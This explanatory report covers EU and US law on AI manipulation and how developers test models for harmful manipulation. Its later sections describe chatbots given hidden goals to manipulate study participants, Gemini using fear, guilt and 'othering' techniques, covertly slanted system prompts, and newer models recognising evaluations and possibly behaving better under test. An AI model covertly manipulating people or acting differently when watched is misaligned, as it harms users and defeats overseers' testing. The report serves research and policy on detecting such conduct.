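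Harm to society is an even harder case. A feed that changed the votes of 0.5% of a million voters, or 5,000 people, could decide a close election without any voter losing money or becoming ill. The guidelines can be read as excluding such a case, because they require the effects on individuals to always be material and significant. But they also direct authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects, and Article 5(1)(a) expressly mentions harm to a "group of persons". This could mean that damage to a group is enough by itself or, more narrowly, that it only adds weight to serious harm to individuals.

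The lawyers Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that, under the 2021 draft of the Act, harm could accumulate without any single event being serious enough to count. The final Act answers part of this objection by recognising harm that builds up over time. But an authority must still show that the AI system, rather than something else in the person's life, probably caused the harm.

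A chatbot with a secret political slant comes closer to a prohibited technique, because its owner deliberately influences the answers through instructions that users don't know about. But a changed opinion about low fertility rates is not a physical, psychological or financial injury. The result could be different if the owner secretly told the chatbot to recommend a fraudulent investment or encourage violence against a minority, since either could cause serious harm.

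The first difficulty in applying the ban to toddlers' videos is identifying the AI system that exploits the child. YouTube's recommender is an AI system and may learn to exploit a toddler's limited self-control, but a finished cartoon is not one, though its creator used AI to make it. Nobody has shown that the ordinary videos cause significant harm, so a case about poor educational quality would probably fail. A system that repeatedly recommended videos encouraging dangerous behaviour would be more likely to break the ban, especially if the company knew about the danger and did little.

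Consumer law may cover some cases that Article 5 doesn't. It forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they don't cause significant harm, but it offers little help against a political slant with no commercial purpose.

### Labels and duties on large platforms

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to disclose their use of AI even when it harms nobody. Companies must inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public, except text that an editor takes responsibility for. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

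These duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The one exception was that generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the rule on machine-readable marks, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains.

Grok's users learn from labels that they are talking to an AI, but not what its owner has told it to say. The deepfake rule applies to material that could pass for real, so an AI-generated cartoon of a horse hatching from an egg may carry only a mark that parents can't see. A feed of posts by real people needs no AI label, even if an AI system chose every post.

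The Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to slow, collective effects. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, public debate, children and mental health. The Commission can act against a poor assessment without proving that a particular user suffered harm. The DSA also bans interface designs that mislead users, requires platforms open to minors to protect minors' privacy and safety, and forbids showing them ads based on profiling.

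Very large platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to an EU official quoted in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). With such low use, the option can't do much to limit the feed's influence. Some users may prefer personalised videos, while others may not know that they have a choice.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

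Most action against platforms has come under the Digital Services Act (DSA). By early December, the European Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings that companies had broken it, but had fined only three, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. None of these fines was for shifting users' political opinions.

The Temu case shows how the duty to assess risks works. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) explains that the online shop had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining whether its own recommender promoted illegal products. Similarly, a platform that wrote only about political polarisation in general would not have assessed the effect of its own feed.

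On 6 November, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image receive more and more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that EU officials called the finding their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

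TikTok's ranking gives viewing time more weight than a user's request to see less of something, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. For example, if a feed added 1 point for each sad video a user watched to the end and subtracted 3 for each press of "not interested", someone who watched ten and rejected two would still have 10 − 6 = 4 points in favour of more sad videos. As one remedy, the Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, which would change the feed's objective.

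TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate, and they could still change before a final decision. Világgazdaság reports that when a journalist asked about radicalisation, an official said the Commission had focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. So although the DSA covers political risks, they remain difficult to prove. An investigation into how Meta handles the visibility of political content is also continuing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

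Grok exposed another weakness in late 2025 and early 2026, when X users got it to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X had never assessed Grok in its risk reports, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they can't enforce the rules even in this case. The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people in photos, with effect from 2 December 2026.

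National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. No fine for manipulation under Article 5 appears to be public as of early December 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. A code of practice explains how developers can comply with these rules. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't remove the need to prove significant harm in a case under Article 5.

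### American law and protected speech

The closest American equivalent to a general rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits. Like Article 5, the Act is therefore easier to apply to a financial scam than to a gradual change in political opinions. A narrower Texas law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. Unlike Article 5, it would not cover a system that learned to do this without anyone intending it.

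The First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech, would be a major obstacle to a broader ban. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderated posts. It sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. A state can't override those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

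The majority did not decide whether this protection extends to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and has no content standards of its own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection would apply if a company left decisions about content to an AI system. X's feed would be hard to classify because it mostly predicts engagement but also hides posts that break the company's rules.

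American law may therefore protect a deliberate political slant more strongly than an accidental one. An owner who tells a feed to promote conservative posts is expressing a political preference, but there may be no expression involved when a program promotes the same posts because they get more replies. Under Article 5, by contrast, evidence of the owner's intention would help an authority show that the technique was manipulative.

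In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as protected speech. The ruling did not settle the question for other courts, and a company that instructed its chatbot to support a political candidate would have a stronger claim that the output was its own speech.

American lawsuits over design features have still put great pressure on platforms. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had deliberately made Facebook and Instagram addictive to children, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. That is more than 15 times the DSA fines combined. But Holt (2026) reports in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that Google, Meta and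 TikTok are challenging a Californian law on addictive features for under-16s. Even rules about design can therefore lead to disputes over free speech.

### The free-expression objection and the reply

Free-speech advocates can object that no neutral test separates manipulation from persuasion. Campaign speeches, sermons and charity appeals use emotion, and editors influence readers by choosing which true facts to print. If accurate information can count as misleading, truth is no longer a complete defence. An official who decides that a message bypassed people's judgement is also deciding that the opinions they formed were not fully their own. Governments will be tempted to say this of messages that help their opponents.

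A law can restrict speech even if the government rarely enforces it, because a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover may remove lawful political posts whenever the rules are unclear. Adults have a right to seek out partisan news and to choose a feed that others consider bad for them. The American government has criticised the EU's platform rules as censorship, and the dispute has led to threats of tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*.

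In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after intelligence reports described a covert TikTok campaign for the candidate who had won the first round. Nobody had measured how many votes the campaign changed. The court did not act under the AI Act, but the case shows that a state can overturn a choice made by millions of voters on the grounds of suspected manipulation.

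Defenders of the ban can reply that freedom of expression doesn't include a right to deceive people into harming themselves. Societies already punish fraud, and the EU has long banned subliminal advertising on television. Debate works only if people know that someone is trying to persuade them and have a chance to respond. Article 5 also applies only when the harm is significant, and the European Commission excludes ordinary advertising and open persuasion from the ban. Regulators can apply it to a scam chatbot or a dangerous toy without judging anyone's politics.

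Rules about design can also avoid favouring a political side. A requirement to give a user's "not interested" feedback more weight than viewing time applies equally to left-wing and right-wing posts. It may still affect some messages more than others, but an official doesn't have to choose which ones. This argument is convincing for addictive feeds and products that endanger children. It is much weaker for a politically slanted chatbot, because an authority can hardly judge the slant without deciding what a fair answer would have been.

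Article 5 requires proof of significant harm, so it does not cover most gradual political influence. Removing that requirement would let authorities act against more covert slants, but it would also give them more power to punish opinions they disliked. Requiring companies to disclose any political instructions in a chatbot's system prompt would carry less of that risk, because officials would only have to check whether the disclosure was complete.

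## How AI developers test for harmful manipulation

Regulators mostly deal with manipulation after it has harmed people, but developers can test for it before releasing a model. Google DeepMind has tested its models on thousands of people. Other leading developers use simpler tests or rely on rules about how customers may use their products.

### Which companies treat it as a danger

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities in new models, tracked persuasion as a severe risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

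OpenAI explained that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and has safeguards to support that rule. The blogger thezvi quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and objects that persuasion is no longer even a research category. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. A usage rule gives the company grounds to close a propagandist's account, but it doesn't measure how persuasive each new model is.

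In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the level as exploratory because research on harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

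The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches this level. Google's reasons are that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. The second reason is weaker for covert influence, because people are unlikely to defend themselves against something they haven't noticed.

Grok's developer, xAI, has moved closer to Google's position, at least in writing. xAI (2025) divided the risks of its models into malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026, xAI (2026) also named harmful manipulation, the EU's term, as one of four main risk areas. The document has a section on specific measures for each of the other three areas, but none for manipulation.

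Anthropic's and Meta's 2025 policies had no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Meta's framework focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it is.

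The chapter describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It focuses especially on influence that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe, though it no longer tracks that risk in its own framework.

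The chapter applies to model developers but not to other companies that build products with their models, so a toymaker that gives a teddy bear a bad system prompt has no duties under it. EPD (2025), a European network of democracy organisations, also objected that the code mentions democratic processes only under harmful manipulation, and too abstractly to be of much use. It wanted the code to name concrete threats to elections, such as using AI to discourage people from voting.

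### A test with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind ran the largest published test by a developer. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. They count influence as manipulation only if it deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason.

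Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups:

- One group chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- Another chatted with a version that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
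- The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a real bonus the same way. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers explained to participants afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

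The table shows where the chatbots' results differed significantly from those of the cards, with all three countries combined.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | Both chatbots did better | Both did better, especially the one told to manipulate | The one with only a hidden goal did worse |
| Switched sides | Both did better | Both did better | Only the one told to manipulate did better |
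| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Both did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or risked bonus money | No clear difference | Both did better | No clear difference |

Gemini had the most influence on financial decisions and the least on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on medical topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did find it more repetitive on those topics. But the health cards it was compared with, which contained supposed reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive, so they were harder for Gemini to outperform.

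Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy questions, although their existing opinions strengthened less. A developer that tests a model only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere.

### Counting manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the version with only a hidden goal. On public policy, however, the version told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing opinions or getting signatures.

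Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while "othering", which means turning people against a group of outsiders, was associated with more. These are only correlations. For example, Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting its arguments, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

The version with only a hidden goal resembles a chatbot that its owner has secretly slanted. More than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the eight techniques, yet it influenced political opinions about as much as the openly manipulative version. An inspector who looked only for those techniques would have missed most of its influence. The result also fits the academic experiments in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts and evidence.

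The results are hard to call manipulation because the researchers measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's side, and an honest argument can move them too. Comparing the chatbots with cards also doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of a conversation in which people can ask questions.

### Results for other models

Google reports the strength of these effects as odds ratios. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the highest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This does not mean that 3.6 times as many people changed their minds. Suppose that 20% of people who read the cards did so, which is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The chatbot's odds would be

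3.6 × 0.25 = 0.9, which is 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 47% of people

Google judged this too low to trigger its early-warning alert, which it sets below the critical level. The card doesn't give the odds ratio that would have triggered the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier study with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where it was told only to help someone reach a decision. Google found no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. Google bases the threshold mainly on that influence, so the more frequent use of manipulative techniques did not bring the model closer to the threshold.

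A small study can easily miss a real difference between two models. Even if 421 people had talked to each model and about half had changed their minds, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

xAI's test involves no people at all. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model plays a game called MakeMeSay against a small, older version of Grok. It has 15 turns to get its opponent to say a secret codeword without using the word itself, and it loses if the opponent guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. But a model can be bad at a word game and still be good at changing a voter's mind, so the score reveals little about its effect on people.

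In another test, closer to everyday use, xAI took questions from real conversations and wrote two versions of each, with the user expressing opposite opinions, such as belief or disbelief in aliens. The answers changed substantially between versions in 35% of pairs for Grok 4.20 and 36% for Grok 4. A chatbot that agrees with everyone can reinforce whatever each user already believes, though it does not push the public in one direction.

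Newer models may be harder to test for manipulation because they more often recognise a test, and could behave better in it than they do with ordinary users. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report on that model, released in late October 2026, found much higher awareness of being evaluated. It is unclear how far this awareness affects the model's behaviour.

### Months, crowds and children

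All these tests are short, so they can miss an influence that builds up slowly. Suppose that 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and 1,000 read cards, and that changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is then

1.96 × 25 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

A chatbot that moved people by 0.2 points per conversation would almost certainly appear harmless in a test of one conversation. If someone had one conversation with it a day for 180 days and the effects added up, the total would be 36 points. The real total would probably be much smaller because persuasion usually fades, but the test wouldn't measure the fading.

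Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they studied individuals and only partly addressed the manipulation of groups or whole societies. Like X's feed, a slanted chatbot could affect people who never use it, so researchers would have no unaffected control group. The study also did not test how well Gemini could write propaganda for someone else to distribute.

These studies did not include children because an ethics committee could hardly let researchers instruct a chatbot to manipulate them. Developers can use simulated children instead, but simulated people are an imperfect substitute even for adults. In Google's tests, Gemini used more manipulative techniques with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people behaved differently in conversation. The human studies also used only text, whereas a toy speaks to a child, possibly every day.

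The same ethical limits apply to tests that could seriously harm adults. Researchers can risk a participant's $3 bonus but not their savings, so they can't directly test whether a model would cause the significant harm required for a violation of Article 5.

### When the developer slants its own model

Google's framework defines misuse as outsiders, or "threat actors", using a model to cause harm. Google considers background checks and limits on access sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. These measures can stop a rogue employee, but not company leaders who order staff to slant the model's output. A test before release also would not catch an instruction that the company adds later, as xAI did with Grok in 2025.

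xAI's framework lists system prompts among its safeguards, because they can tell a model to refuse harmful requests. The same tool can introduce a slant, and it becomes more powerful as models get better at following instructions. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32% of cases when the system prompt encouraged it, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI describes this as a side effect of better obedience to system prompts.

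Outside audits are one proposed remedy. The EU's code already requires independent evaluators, but it exempts models that are "similarly safe" to one that has passed, and developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The outside tests that companies describe also tend to cover other dangers. For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on malicious users. They found few overtly harmful answers, but that result doesn't rule out political slant, which can appear in a polite answer.

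Auditors could test a chatbot for slant by asking it pairs of matched questions, one about each side of an issue. They would use ordinary accounts so that the developer couldn't give them special treatment. If they asked 400 pairs and recorded which side got the more favourable answer, a fair chatbot would favour each side about 200 times, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 20. The smallest slant auditors could detect would therefore be about 55%, or 220 pairs favouring one side. They would have to repeat the audit regularly because system prompts change. People will also disagree about which questions match.

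Publishing system prompts is another proposed remedy, but the hidden additions to Grok's prompt showed that outsiders can't be sure a published prompt is complete. An auditor with access to the company's servers could compare it with the text the model actually receives. Even a complete prompt would not reveal a slant introduced in training, so the auditor would also need to see the company's instructions to the people or programs that rated the model's answers.
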